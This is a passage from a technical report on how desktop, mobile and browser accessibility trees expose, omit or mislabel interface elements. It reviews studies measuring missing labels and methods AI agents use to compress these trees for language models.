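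With Qt and Flutter, the results depend more on the application's developer. In Qt Quick, Qt's newer way of building interfaces, developers often make a button from a coloured rectangle and an invisible clickable area. Neither part has a useful role unless the developer adds one, whereas Qt's ready-made button already has one. Flutter draws every pixel itself and keeps a separate semantics tree, much as Compose does. Its standard widgets fill in that tree, but a custom drawing adds nothing unless the developer describes it. Flutter's engine translates the tree for Windows using a version of Chromium's Windows accessibility code.

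### Why a Chromium window can look empty

Chromium has detailed accessibility code for all three systems, but a client that inspects Chrome may find the tabs and the address bar without any of the page's content. The same can happen with applications built with Electron, a toolkit that packages a web page and a copy of Chromium as a desktop application.

The cause is how Chromium separates its processes. One browser process runs the window, while web pages run in renderer processes, typically one for each tab. According to Chromium's *Accessibility Technical Documentation*, only the renderer has the page's structure, but for security reasons it is not allowed to communicate with the operating system. The browser process must therefore keep a copy of the page's accessibility tree and use it to answer clients.

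Keeping the copy current takes a lot of work. *FAQ*, an undated document on Chromium's accessibility performance, explains that accessibility calls require an immediate answer, so the renderer has to send almost everything in advance, down to the rectangle around each character. In *Improving the performance of Chromium accessibility*, Elwasefi found that scrolling a page marked elements as changed more than 20 times a second, and each time the renderer resent all their properties, although only the scroll position was different. Elwasefi fixed that fault, but updating the copy still takes a lot of work, and Chromium leaves page trees off until a client appears to need them.

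On Windows, the tree comes on in stages, which Chromium's source code sets out:

1. The client finds the window and makes a basic query. Chromium turns on accessibility for the browser's own interface. The client can now find the web document, but not what is inside it.
2. The client requests a property of something in the page. Chromium turns on a basic page tree.
3. The browser process tells the renderer to build the tree. The renderer sends it back, and the browser process merges it into its copy.
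4. Requests for more specialised data, such as the page's HTML attributes, turn on further parts.

A client that reads the window only once, before step 3 is complete, may get an almost empty page. It should query the document, wait briefly and read again before concluding that the page has no content. Identifiers can become available later than other metadata. In an older version of Chromium's Windows code, `AutomationId` depended on HTML data that Chromium turned on only after a client asked for that property.

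### Turning the tree on from Windows and macOS

UI Automation does not identify the client to the provider, so Chromium on Windows has to infer what the client needs from its requests. Chromium also tests clients of the older interfaces by announcing an alert from an invisible object that only assistive software should have any reason to query. Querying this object used to be enough to turn on the page tree, but too much other software did so. According to the Chromium project, the client now also has to request an element's name. Requesting a role does not count, because a Windows text-input component has been known to check the role of every new window.

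Once a client has asked for enough detail, Chromium checks for particular screen readers. It looks for files that JAWS and NVDA load into the browser's process, and for a Windows registry entry that shows whether Narrator, the built-in screen reader, is running. If it detects one of these screen readers, it turns on the complete accessibility tree. Chromium normally can't detect an automation tool this way, so the tool has to get the data through its own requests.

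On macOS, Chromium turns on its complete accessibility tree when it detects that VoiceOver is running. Other clients can request the tree by setting an undocumented attribute, `AXEnhancedUserInterface`, on the application. Chromium waits until requests to change the attribute have stopped for two seconds, because macOS 14 sometimes switches it on and off for no apparent reason. If a client only reads the application's role, Chromium turns on just a basic page tree on older systems, and on macOS 14 or later it may expose only the browser's own interface.

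Electron has its own attribute, `AXManualAccessibility`. Electron's *Special attribute for macOS accessibility* explains that VoiceOver had already reserved the other attribute and that people using different tools couldn't turn the tree on without running VoiceOver. According to Electron's source code, setting either attribute now works. Electron's *Accessibility* also describes a function, `app.setAccessibilitySupportEnabled`, that developers can connect to a user preference.

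Windows has no equivalent attribute. If queries don't turn on the accessibility tree, the usual remedy is to start the browser or Electron application with `--force-renderer-accessibility`. With no value, this switch turns on everything a screen reader would receive. The value `form-controls` gives a much smaller tree, which is intended for password managers and would omit much of what an agent needs. Another switch, `--disable-renderer-accessibility`, keeps page trees off regardless of what the client requests. The *FAQ* recommends it to people whose browser has become slow, so it may be the cause when a page stays empty on only one computer.

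The opposite case is probably more common in testing. Elwasefi says that accessibility code is active for about 5 to 10% of Chrome's users, often because of a password manager or antivirus program. text/plain's *Accessibility (UIA) Troubleshooting* (2021) adds the Text Cursor Indicator, a Windows feature that makes the cursor easier to see. A script written on a machine running any of these may find a complete page on the first read, but fail on a newly installed server where nothing else has turned the tree on.

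Chromium does not pass changes in accessibility settings to a background tab until the user brings it into view, so a tab that has never been visible has no accessibility tree. Chromium also has an option to discard the trees of tabs that have been hidden for about five minutes, except the five most recently hidden. The option does not apply when Chromium has detected a screen reader, because rebuilding the tree could make the user lose their place. This exemption does not cover an agent that works across many tabs, so the agent may have to bring each tab to the front before reading it.

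### Chrome's current UI Automation support

Beaudry's *Introducing UIA support on Windows* announced that Chrome would gradually move from the Windows emulation layer to direct UI Automation support, starting with Chrome 126. Google made direct support the default in Chrome 138, but companies could use a policy setting to restore the old behaviour through Chrome 146. Blue Prism told customers that Chrome 147, due on 7 April 2026, would permanently remove the setting.

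Direct support changes the route a query takes, but Chrome still builds page trees on demand. Direct support can also break existing automation. Blue Prism warned that scripts might no longer find elements captured through the old layer, even if the page has not changed, because the new provider sometimes represents a page differently.

Firefox has made a similar move. In *Intent to ship*, Teh (2025) planned to turn on UI Automation by default in Firefox 143 and noted that NVDA and JAWS did not yet use it for web pages. These screen readers use older interfaces, which Chromium has always supported directly. A web application that works well with both can still have faults that affect only UI Automation clients.

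### Canvases, games, remote desktops and web views

Some content has no elements of its own in the accessibility tree, even when the toolkit and the browser work properly. An HTML canvas, a rectangle in which a page can draw anything, appears in the tree as a single element, whether it contains a chart, a map or a spreadsheet. The developer can put ordinary HTML inside the canvas element as an alternative, and browsers include that in the tree. Google Docs draws its documents on a canvas and has a screen-reader setting that makes the text available.

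Most games draw their menus and scenery on one surface, so a desktop accessibility client gets the window and its title-bar buttons but no elements for menu items such as "New game" or "Settings". Muryn and colleagues treat a Mac application that reports only the close, minimize and maximize buttons as having no accessibility metadata. Some game engines, including Unity, let developers supply a separate hierarchy for screen readers, but developers have to build it and keep it consistent with what the game draws.

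An application used through a remote desktop may have a complete accessibility tree on the remote computer, but the connection sends a picture of the screen to the local computer and key presses and clicks back. The local tree then contains one large element with no children. An automation program can read the full tree if it runs on the remote computer or communicates with a helper program installed there. Companies that provide access to their systems only through a remote desktop often allow neither.

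Web views, the browser panels that many shopping and banking apps use for part of their interface on phones, usually expose more metadata. On Android, a web view is a single view that reports the contents of the page as virtual nodes, so a service may find native buttons and web links in the same tree. The labels on those nodes come from the web page, so an app developer who has labelled every native button may have no control over the labels on another company's payment page. A service that reads the screen as the page opens may also find the web view still empty.

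### Why developers leave labels out

A missing label doesn't change what a sighted developer sees. The microphone button from the chat application still shows a microphone and still records when clicked. A colleague would probably notice a wrong colour or picture the same day, but a missing label can go unnoticed until someone runs a screen reader, and many development teams have nobody who uses one regularly. Interface tests may not catch it either, because a test that finds the button by its identifier passes whether or not the button has a label.

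Someone also has to write each label, have it translated and update it when the button's purpose changes. This is quick for one button, but an application with hundreds of icons needs a routine for it, and work that most customers will never notice is easy to postpone.

Automatic checkers catch the simplest omissions. Lint, a checker in Android's development tools, can warn when an image button in a layout file has no content description, but it can't judge whether a description is useful. If a developer labels three buttons "image" to clear the warnings, Lint will accept the labels, but a client still can't tell the buttons apart. Checkers that examine a running application normally test only the screen that is open, so they may miss a dialog that appears after a failed payment.

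Most of these checkers also start from the accessibility tree, so the worst cases can produce the fewest warnings. A checker can report a standard button without a label, because the button is in the tree with an empty field, but it cannot report a button that the developer has drawn onto a larger surface, because that button is not in the tree.

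## How often labels and elements are missing or wrong

To count every fault, people have to compare the tree with the screen, and few research groups have done this. Others have counted faults visible in the tree itself, such as empty label fields, because a program can check millions of elements for these.

### Six kinds of fault

The faults differ in how easily a client can detect them:

| Fault | Example | Can a client detect it from the tree? |
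|---|---|---|
| Element absent | A button that the application draws itself has no entry | No |
| Label absent | A microphone button has no text or description | Yes, because the label fields are empty |
| Wrong role | GitHub Desktop reports some buttons as static text | Sometimes, if the element's actions contradict its role |
| Displaced box | The box is to the left of the visible button | Rarely |
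| Invisible element still listed | A closed pop-up stays in the tree | Sometimes, from visibility flags |
| Useless label | Three buttons all have the label "image" | Only if the label is obviously generic or repeated |

The GitHub Desktop example comes from Muryn and colleagues.

Sometimes the accessibility tree contains an area of the window but not the controls inside it. *Tactile* describes custom views that expose a large container without useful children. *TargetFinder* (Ben Akouche, Nancel and colleagues, 2026) points out that a client can also request a control and receive its container or the whole window. If a script then clicks the centre of that larger area, it may hit empty space or a different control.

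A misplaced bounding box mainly affects synthetic input, such as simulated clicks. Ben Akouche and colleagues name display scaling as one cause. Suppose Windows scales the display to 150% and a button is 900 pixels from the left edge of the screen. If the application reports the button's position in unscaled units, it reports 600. A client that treats the number as pixels then clicks 300 pixels too far to the left.

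A useless label such as "image" can do more harm than an empty one. A client can detect an empty label and try the identifier or analyze the picture instead, but it may accept "image" as a valid description. Google's Accessibility Scanner, like Lint, can miss such labels. *ScreenAudit* (2025) examines problems that students found with the TalkBack screen reader but the scanner could not identify. One was a share control with only the default prompt, "Double tap to activate".

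### Missing content descriptions on Android

The best recent figures for Android cover one fault, the missing content description. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 17.4 million elements in Rico and AndroidControl, two collections of screens that researchers use to train and test AI agents. Rico contains 66,261 screens from a 2017 crawl of more than 9,300 free apps. AndroidControl, from 2024, contains recordings of people carrying out tasks on a phone, and the study used about half of them (7,623 recordings, with 49,822 screens).

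Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich first removed elements that were invisible or had no area. Under their rule, a remaining element needs a content description if it meets all of these conditions:

- It shows no text.
- It is an image, a button or an input control, or it responds to a tap or a long press.
- It is not a container or a web view.

Coverage is then

*coverage = elements that need a description and have one ÷ elements that need a description*

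In the chat application described earlier, the microphone button needs a description, but the Send button does not because it shows its own text. The layout row that holds them does not need one either. A decorative line counts as needing a description if the developer added it as an image, even though a screen reader should skip it.

| Elements that need a description | Coverage in Rico (2017) | Coverage in AndroidControl (2024) |
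|---|---|---|
| All | 17.74% | 57.27% |
| Buttons | 45.28% | 72.26% |
| Images | 9.62% | 58.42% |
| Input controls | 2.20% | 27.21% |
| Tappable images and buttons without text | 33.20% | 62.75% |

An element that appears on ten screens counts ten times, so one popular app can affect the result. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested this by repeatedly drawing random sets of whole apps from the data. Coverage in AndroidControl ranged from about 56% to 59% across these sets, so the overall figure does not depend on a few apps.

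Input controls, such as text boxes, check boxes, switches and pickers, have the lowest label coverage in both Rico and AndroidControl. Unlike Rico, AndroidControl records hint text, but counting it as a label raises coverage there only from 27.21% to 30.99%.

For text boxes, however, an empty content description may be correct. *Accessible or Not?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2022) lists the faults that Google's testing framework reports, including an editable text box that has a content description. A screen reader may read the description aloud instead of what the user has typed. A developer can label the box by linking it to nearby text. The coverage figure does not count such labels, so it does not mean that a client would be unable to identify 73% of input controls.

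### Placeholder labels and decorative images

Some descriptions give no useful information. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich counted a description as a placeholder if it named the type of control ("button"), repeated the element's identifier, or was only a single character or a number. Placeholders made up 10.25% of the descriptions in Rico and 1.95% of those in AndroidControl. Treating them as missing lowers coverage to 15.92% in Rico and 56.15% in AndroidControl.

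The placeholder test cannot detect a well-written but wrong label, such as "Archive" on a button that deletes a message. The true share of useless labels is therefore higher, but measuring it requires comparing each label with what its control does.

The coverage figures are lower bounds because the tree does not show whether an image is decorative, so every decorative image without a description counts as a fault even though it needs none. To check their rule, the two researchers independently classified 300 elements by hand. They agreed on the label status of 93.3%, and 11 of their 20 disagreements were about whether an element without a description needed one.

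Elements that get their label from somewhere else, such as the Wi-Fi switch described earlier, can also count as faults, even though a client can identify the switch by reading the whole row.

### Why 2017 and 2024 do not show a trend

Coverage is 39.5 percentage points higher in AndroidControl than in Rico, but this does not show that Android apps improved by that much in seven years. Rico came from a broad crawl of free apps, whereas the full AndroidControl collection covers 833 apps chosen for demonstrating tasks. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich think the chosen apps are probably better maintained. The datasets also differ in Android version and in how the screens were recorded.

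One testable difference is that Rico records the classes from which each element's class derives, which makes it easier to recognise a customised button as a button. Using this information raises Rico's coverage from 17.74% to 19.36%, so this difference accounts for only 1.6 percentage points of the gap. No similar correction is available for the choice of apps.

Measuring change over time requires following the same apps, as Fok, Zhong and colleagues did in *A Large-Scale Longitudinal Analysis of Missing Label Accessibility Failures in Android Apps*, which used monthly snapshots of 312 apps over 16 months. Chen and colleagues compared successive versions of apps and found that 96% of accessibility faults remained unfixed, whereas an earlier study had reported that developers fixed 47%. Chen and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the earlier study's testing tool, which did not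 consistently reach the same screens in each app. If such a tool finds an unlabelled button in one version but does not reach that screen in the next, the fault appears to have been fixed.

Labelling also varies widely between apps, so an average is of little use to an automation developer who needs one particular app. CREATE, an accessibility research centre at the University of Washington, describes an older audit of Android apps in *Large scale analysis finds many mobile apps are inaccessible*. Of 8,901 apps, 23% had labels on all their icons and images, and another 23% had none. App ratings do not help either. In Rico, coverage was 19.38% for apps rated below 3.5 stars and 17.61% for those rated above 4.5.

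### Labels on the icons that people touched

AndroidControl also shows which elements people used. It records the coordinates of each tap, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich worked out which element was at that point. If the element was not clickable, they used the nearest clickable element above it in the tree. They then compared the touched elements with the others on the same screens:

| Elements compared | Touched elements with a description | Other elements with a description | Difference in points |
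|---|---|---|---|
| All that need a description | 54.1% | 56.9% | −2.7 |
| Clickable elements only | 55.9% | 52.6% | +3.3 |
| Tappable images and buttons without text | 70.0% | 61.0% | +9.0 |

The first row compares mostly clickable elements with a group made up largely of images that can't be tapped. The last row is a fairer comparison, in which the touched icons had descriptions 9.0 percentage points more often. About 5.5 points of that gap arise because people visited screens whose icons were better described overall, and the other 3.5 because they touched better-described icons within those screens.

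People could see the icons whether or not they had descriptions, so a likely explanation is that developers take more care over the buttons people use most. Whatever the reason, an agent tested on these tasks operates icons that are better labelled than the rest. Its score may be too high if its real users ask for less common functions, although the recordings cannot show whether they do. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend reporting an agent's success separately for targets with and without a description.

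They also looked for a link between missing descriptions and longer demonstrations. Demonstrations with a below-median share of described elements took 5.71 steps on average, compared with 5.39 for the rest. A first statistical model appeared to confirm the link. After adjusting for the total number of elements on the screens visited, full coverage was associated with about 18% fewer steps than no coverage.

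That adjustment was misleading, because a longer recording visits more screens and so contains more elements. When the researchers used only the first screen inside the app, the link disappeared. The estimated difference was 1.4%, with a range from about 10% fewer steps to 9% more. The people in the recordings could see the screen, so this result does not show that agents can do without labels.

### Invisible elements and uninformative class names

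*Learning to Denoise Raw Mobile UI Layouts for Improving Datasets at Scale* (Li, Baechler and colleagues, 2022) covers the opposite fault, trees that contain extra elements. Fifteen workers spent 1,577 hours comparing 59,555 Rico screens with their recorded elements. They marked an element as invalid if its box did not match a valid object in the screenshot. Invalid elements included invisible elements, misplaced boxes, and greyed-out controls behind a dialog.

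Invalid elements appeared on 22,273 screens, or 37.4%, and made up roughly 11% of all elements. Li and colleagues had already removed elements that Android marked as invisible, along with very small boxes and empty containers, before the workers began, so the share in the original trees must have been higher.

Developers don't cause all of these mismatches. The tree and the screenshot may come from slightly different moments, so an element that has just disappeared can be in one but not the other. An agent that reads both can have the same problem.

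The Rico screens also show that Android class names give little information about an element's role. Li and colleagues counted 9,331 different class names. Some, such as `View`, are too general to identify a control. Others, such as `ColombiaNativeAdView`, belong to one product, and a client is unlikely to have a rule for them. An earlier set of hand-written rules covered only 46 class names.

### Do more than 90% of screens contain an error?

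*HIDAgent* (Bigham, 2026) states that more than 90% of iOS screens, Android screens and web pages contain at least one metadata error. The sources for iOS and Android do not quite support this.

The iOS figure comes from *Screen Recognition*, an Apple study by Zhang, de Greef, Bigham and colleagues (2021). Workers drew boxes around every visible element on 77,637 screens from 4,068 iPhone apps, and the researchers compared these boxes with the elements available to a screen reader. On 59% of screens, at least one visible element had no match. The figure above 90% refers to apps, 94% of which had at least one such screen. On 4% of screens, the app exposed no elements.

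The 59% is an estimate. The workers may have drawn boxes around decorations that a screen reader does not need, which would inflate the figure, but the lenient rules for matching boxes would lower it.

For Android, Bigham cites Chen and colleagues, who tested 17,417 screens from 2,270 apps with Google's testing framework. They found severe problems in 89% of apps, again counting apps rather than screens. The three most common faults were undersized touch targets, low-contrast text and missing labels. The first two can make an app hard to use, but they are not metadata errors and do not stop a client from reading the tree.

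For the same 17,417 Android screens, Chen and colleagues report 86,767 faults and an average of 6.5 per screen, but dividing the total by the number of screens gives only 5.0. The published average may therefore leave out screens without faults. If so, about 77% of screens had at least one fault, including faults of size and contrast.

For web pages, Bigham cites the web accessibility organisation WebAIM. That figure does not cover the native controls of phone or desktop applications.

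The share of screens with at least one error also depends heavily on the number of elements. Suppose 5% of elements are faulty and the faults occur at random. The chance that a screen with *n* elements has at least one fault is

*1 − 0.95ⁿ*

If each element independently had a 5% chance of being faulty, 68% of phone screens with 22 elements would contain at least one fault, compared with more than 99.9% of Mac screens with 192 elements, even though the metadata quality is the same. Real faults cluster in particular apps, so the actual shares would be lower. The share of faulty elements is still more informative for an automation developer than the share of screens with any error.

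### A survey of Mac applications

Muryn and colleagues rated whole applications by hand. They drew each application's elements and groups over a picture of its window and looked for differences. They gave one of three ratings:

- **Full:** every visible element is in the tree, its box is correct, and small elements are in sensible groups.
- **Partial:** some elements are present, but some boxes are wrong or groups are missing.
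- **None:** the tree is empty or contains only the window's title-bar buttons.

They rated 99 popular free applications and a random sample of 452 from the Mac App Store and Homebrew Cask, a catalogue of Mac software. For the random sample, the introduction and the results table give different figures:

| Sample | Full | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular applications | 36.4% | 45.9% | 17.7% |
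| Random applications, results table | 29.4% | 37.8% | 32.7% |
| Random applications, introduction | 33% | 27% | 40% |

A later abstract from Muryn and colleagues repeats that 33% of Mac applications provide complete support, but it doesn't show which version is correct because it gives no new breakdown. The results table is probably more reliable, because its figures are more precise and its written description repeats them. Both versions put full support at about a third or less, but they differ on whether partial support or no support is more common among the rest.

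In the results table, full support was 7 percentage points more common among popular applications than among random ones. With only 99 popular applications, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. The 15-point difference in the share with no metadata is much less likely to be due to chance. Popular Mac applications are therefore more likely to expose some useful metadata, but there is no good evidence that they are more likely to have full support.

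The ratings can make applications look easier to automate than they are, because Muryn and colleagues did not check labels. An application full of unlabelled buttons could still receive the highest rating. They say that names, descriptions and values are frequently missing from Mac accessibility trees, but their survey does not show how often.

The ratings are strict in one respect, because a single misplaced box lowers an application from full to partial even if a script could still press every button it needs. The partial group may therefore include applications that are easy to automate and others that are nearly unusable. Some applications, such as those built with Electron, can also look empty only because nothing has turned on their accessibility tree.

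### Older measurements on Windows

No comparable recent survey of Windows applications appears to exist. The closest figures come from studies of mouse use, in which researchers needed to know the size and position of each control a person clicked.

In *Automatically identifying targets users interact with during real world tasks* (2010), Hurst, Hudson and Mankoff collected 1,355 clicked targets in eight popular applications, and the accessibility API alone correctly identified 74% of them. Evans and Wobbrock achieved 67% precision with the Windows automation API, according to Ben Akouche and colleagues. A third study, on Mac OS X and Linux, obtained only about 22% of the possible target boxes.

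These percentages don't estimate how many Windows controls have good metadata today, because eight applications are a small sample and many desktop programs now use Chromium, unlike in 2010. The studies also looked only at controls that people clicked, which may suit automation because it mostly needs the same controls. A control can also have a correct position but no useful label.

More recent work on Windows describes faults without measuring how common they are. *ScaleCUA* (2025) collected Windows screens to train AI agents and found that the accessibility trees included covered elements, such as controls behind an open drop-down list. The researchers removed many of these entries by looking for boxes that contained only a solid colour in the screenshot.

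For now, a company that wants to automate a Windows program has to do its own testing of that program. It can open each window the task requires, list the controls the script will use, and check that each one appears in the accessibility tree with a usable label, the right role and a correct bounding box. A script that needs only 12 controls can work well in an application with hundreds of faults if none of them affect those 12.

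## Reducing the tree to a form a language model can use

A script that needs 12 controls can ignore the rest of the tree, but a language model processes all the text the agent's program sends it. Each extra line adds cost and another chance to pick the wrong element. Many agents therefore flatten the tree into a list with one line per element and leave out elements the model is unlikely to need.

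### Problems with a raw tree

Language models read text as tokens, each a short word or part of a longer one. In *From User Interface to Agent Interface*, Ran, Gong and colleagues (2025) logged the prompts that three agents sent to their models. The description of the interface took up 80 to 99% of the tokens. It averaged about 2,800 tokens for an Android screen and 51,600 for a web page, while the rest of the prompt took 430 to 710. The web agents read the DOM, the browser's internal tree of the page, which is usually larger than the accessibility tree. An agent that reads a 51,600-token page before each of 20 steps processes more than a million tokens.

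Much of this length comes from how developers build interfaces. In an example from Ran and colleagues, a search box that looks like one object to the user consists of 8 to 12 nodes, including separate nodes for the container, placeholder text, icon and background.

Length is not the only problem. Takeshita, Kawada and colleagues (2026), in *A11y-Compressor*, describe several others in the flattened trees of Linux applications:

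- The same visible object can appear twice, for example as a button called "OK" and as static text reading "OK", and only one of them may respond to a click.
- Hidden elements appear alongside visible ones.
- A pop-up appears at the same level as the elements it covers. In one test, a privacy dialog covered a flight-booking page, and the agent kept trying to use the page behind it.
- Each line gives the top-left corner and size of a box, so the model has to calculate where to click.
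- Long paragraphs take up space even when they have nothing to do with the task.

### From tree to list

The rules differ between agents, but a typical program works in roughly this order:

1. **Choose the window.** Keep the active window and any dialog in front of it. Starting from one of the smaller tree views that Windows and Android offer leaves less to remove later.
2. **Drop invisible and tiny elements.** An element one or two pixels wide is usually a separator or a leftover from the layout.
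3. **Keep interactive roles,** such as buttons, links and text boxes. Static text has to stay until the next step, because it may contain a control's only label.
4. **Merge text with the control it belongs to,** which is usually its parent.
5. **Number the remaining elements.**
6. **Write one line for each,** with its number, role, label and any state that matters.

Suppose the chat application is open in front of a notes program, and the two windows contain 12 elements between them:

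| Element | Result |
|---|---|
| Window "Notes" | Removed in step 1 |
| Button "Delete" in the Notes window | Removed in step 1 |
| Button "Emoji" in a closed panel | Removed in step 2 |
| Separator, 1 pixel wide | Removed in step 2 |
| Window "Chat" | Removed in step 3 |
| Unlabelled group used for layout | Removed in step 3 |
| Static text "Message" inside the text box | Merged with the text box in step 4 |
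| Static text "Send" inside the Send button | Merged with the button in step 4 |
| Button "Call" | Kept |
| Text box with no label of its own | Kept, with the label "Message" |
| Button "Attach file" | Kept |
| Button "Send" | Kept |

The model receives four lines:

```
1  button    "Call"
2  text box  "Message", empty
3  button    "Attach file"
4  button    "Send", disabled
```

The program records which element each number refers to. When the model chooses to press number 4, the program can request a semantic action from the Send button, so the model does not need coordinates. From the word "disabled", the model can infer that it probably has to enter a message first.

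The numbers apply only to one reading of the window. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti et al., 2026) examined web agents that save successful sequences of actions for reuse. Some saved sequences referred to elements by number, so if the page reloaded after the first action, a later number could refer to a different element or to nothing.

### Removing only repeated text

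The most cautious reduction removes duplicate text. Hajimiri and colleagues delete a static text element when its parent's label already contains the same words. They keep it in headings, paragraphs and similar elements, where it is the actual content. Before comparing the text, they strip out icon characters, which could prevent a match.

They tested this rule on WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites, using Google's Gemini 3 Flash and a limit of 10 steps. The figures are averages of three runs:

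| Website | Tokens per task, before → after | Success rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Online shop | 48,000 → 41,700 | 45.8% → 46.4% |
| Discussion forum | 75,200 → 70,800 | 45.3% → 47.2% |
| Shop administration | 103,500 → 85,500 | 48.7% → 51.7% |
| Software development | 65,600 → 60,900 | 27.2% → 27.0% |

The rule reduced token use by 6 to 17% but had no consistent effect on success. Success on shop administration rose by 2.9 percentage points here, but fell by 1.5 points with a limit of 15 steps.

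Ran and colleagues save more by also merging elements that exist only for layout into their parents, working from the bottom of the tree upwards. A language model writes the merging program in advance, in a restricted language built around merge operations, and revises it after automatic checks for lost information and tokens saved. The finished program is ordinary code, so the agent does not need an extra model call each time it reads a screen. In tests on Android and the web, the system reduced the tokens used for the interface by 49 to 56% on average, and the agents did as well as before or better. At the messaging service WeChat, it increased queries handled per minute by 35% and cut the delay by 26%.

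Flattening the tree does not necessarily make the text shorter. In *MobiBench*, Im, Jo and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 two descriptions of the same Android screens. One was an HTML-like tree that kept the containers, and the other was a flat list of interactive elements. The model completed 27.2% of 508 tasks with the tree and 28.1% with the list, a difference of five tasks. The list cost more, at about 4.0 cents per task compared with 3.4. Repeating every attribute name on every line can easily add as much text as leaving out the containers removes.

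### Cleaning rules for macOS

The *ScaleCUA* team needed clean lists of elements to train AI agents. On macOS, its program starts from the active window and applies these rules:

- **Scale the boxes to device pixels.** The accessibility API reports positions in logical units, while a screenshot consists of physical pixels. The program multiplies each box by the display's scale factor.
- **Keep only interactive roles,** such as `AXButton`, `AXPopUpButton` and `AXTextField`.
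- **Discard any box with a width or height of 2 pixels or less.**
- **Discard elements with no text.** An element goes if its text, description and value are all empty or contain only punctuation.
- **Merge overlapping text.** If `AXStaticText` elements overlap with the control they belong to, one tight box replaces them all.

An agent can't always copy these rules directly. Scaling boxes to pixels makes sense for training data, which has to match screenshots, but simulated clicks on a Mac use logical units. An agent that scales the boxes has to convert the coordinates back before it clicks.

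One of the team's Windows rules removes controls with words such as "close" or "save" in their labels, because the data-collection program explores applications by pressing controls at random, and pressing these might interrupt the exploration. The rule would be harmful in an agent, which needs the Save button when it has to save a document.

The Android rules are stricter about size and more lenient about labels. They discard elements less than 5 pixels wide or 15 pixels high, but they keep an element with no text or description if it responds to taps or can take focus. They would therefore keep the unlabelled microphone button from the chat application, which the macOS rules would discard.

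### Testing a compressed tree

Takeshita and colleagues start from a flattened tree and compress it in three stages.

The first stage separates pop-ups from the background. The program compares the current list of elements with the previous one. If enough of the old elements are still in place, it treats any new ones as a possible pop-up and checks for supporting evidence, such as a dialog role or a button labelled "Cancel". When there is no earlier list of the same screen, it looks for groups of elements containing words such as "cookie" and "accept".

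The second stage removes redundancy. In general, two elements count as duplicates if their centres are within 20 pixels of each other and their labels either match or one contains the other. The program keeps the more interactive one, so a button called "OK" replaces static text reading "OK". It also replaces each bounding box with its centre and shortens long paragraphs. If a paragraph contains a keyword from the user's instruction, the program keeps 50 characters on either side of the first match. Otherwise it keeps the first 100 characters.

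The third stage groups the remaining elements into regions, such as the menu bar, toolbar and main content.

Takeshita and colleagues tested the result on 358 tasks from OSWorld, using Qwen3-VL-32B, an openly available model from Alibaba that reads both text and images. The agent had up to 15 steps for each task and two tries, and a task counted as solved if either try succeeded. They also tested LineRetriever, an earlier method in which a smaller language model selects the lines that seem relevant:

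| Input | Success rate | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | 7.0% | 25 |
| Flattened tree | 15.6% | 56 |
| Lines selected by LineRetriever | 15.1% | 54 |
| Compressed tree | 20.7% | 74 |

The compressed tree used 22% as many tokens as the flattened one, and averaged no more than about 3,500 tokens in any group of applications. The agent also solved 18 more tasks with it. Eight of these were in two programs, the word processor LibreOffice Writer and the email program Thunderbird. With each of the four inputs, the agent solved 10 of the 93 tasks that involved several applications.

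The shorter input does not fully explain the higher success rate. When Takeshita and colleagues used only the second stage, the agent solved 15.6% of the tasks, the same as with the flattened tree. With only the first or only the third stage, it solved 13.4%. The success rate improved only when all three stages were combined, though the researchers did not test the stages in pairs.

The size of the improvement may not carry over to Windows, macOS or Android. OSWorld runs on Linux, and Takeshita and colleagues wrote their rules for its applications after studying 145 screens. They kept those screens separate from the test tasks, but some rules depend on the layout of a particular program. One rule for the code editor VS Code, for example, assigns anything in the bottom 4% of the screen to the status bar. A company's in-house accounting program would probably need new rules.

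Stronger models score far higher, even without a tree. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results for a revised version of the benchmark, listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August 2026, with no accessibility tree and up to 100 steps. Holo3-35B-A3B, a specialised model whose name indicates 35 billion parameters, reached 80.4% under the same conditions, so a model can do well without being much larger than Qwen3-VL-32B.

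The longer step limit explains part of the gap. On the same leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps and 62.9% with 100. Even so, the 7.0% result for screenshots mainly reflects the model and setup that Takeshita and colleagues used. Their results are most relevant to a company that runs a small model on its own computers and wants to keep the input short. They have not yet tested whether a compressed tree also helps larger commercial models.

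### What filtering throws away

Such rules are especially likely to remove a button that is necessary but unlabelled. Suppose the chat window in the example also contains the unlabelled microphone button. The macOS rule against elements with no text would remove it, even though it works. A model asked to record a voice message would then receive the same four lines as before, with no sign that a fifth control exists.

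In the Android recordings that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined, about 37% of tappable images and buttons without text had no content description. A filter that required a label would remove all of these except those it first matched with nearby text.

For web pages, *ScaleCUA* argues that aggressive filtering is worth the loss of some valid elements. This is reasonable for a training set with 17 million examples, where one missing button makes almost no difference, but an agent in the middle of a task may be unable to continue without that button.

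The program can keep the button by adding a short line such as `5  button  no label, identifier "mic-button"`, which uses perhaps 15 tokens. If the identifier doesn't help, the model can request a picture of the button.

Keeping only interactive roles can also remove the answer to the user's question. An invoice total and the message "Payment failed" are both static text. An agent that must read information or check the result of an action needs a rule that keeps such text. Shortening paragraphs carries a similar risk. If the instruction mentions a refund and the word appears twice in a long paragraph, Takeshita and colleagues' method keeps only the text around the first mention, even if the deadline is next to the second.

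A language model used as the filter can still leave out lines the agent needs. In the flight-booking test, LineRetriever left out the lines describing the privacy dialog. The agent clicked on the page behind it, saw no change and switched to the keyboard. Its keystrokes moved the focus to the browser's address bar and reloaded the page, which closed the dialog by accident.

An agent can also let the model request more of the tree when it needs it. In *MCP-Driven Accessibility Tree Standardization for AI-Powered Screen Reader Agents*, Ramineni, Saksena and colleagues (2026) propose an interface that would let a model read one branch or search for elements by role or name. They have not built or tested it, and they acknowledge that unlabelled buttons would remain a problem. A search for "microphone" would still find nothing in the chat window, but a search for all buttons would return the unlabelled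 one. This kind of search can work with any of the filters described here, as long as the agent's program keeps the full tree in memory after sending the short list to the model.

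## Filling gaps with text recognition and computer vision

A control that an application leaves out of its accessibility tree usually still appears on the screen, so an automation program can take a screenshot and look for it there. Optical character recognition (OCR) reads the text in the image. An object detector, a model trained to draw boxes around things such as buttons and icons, finds controls that have no text. Existing systems use these tools in three ways:

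- They read the tree and add any controls that only the detector found.
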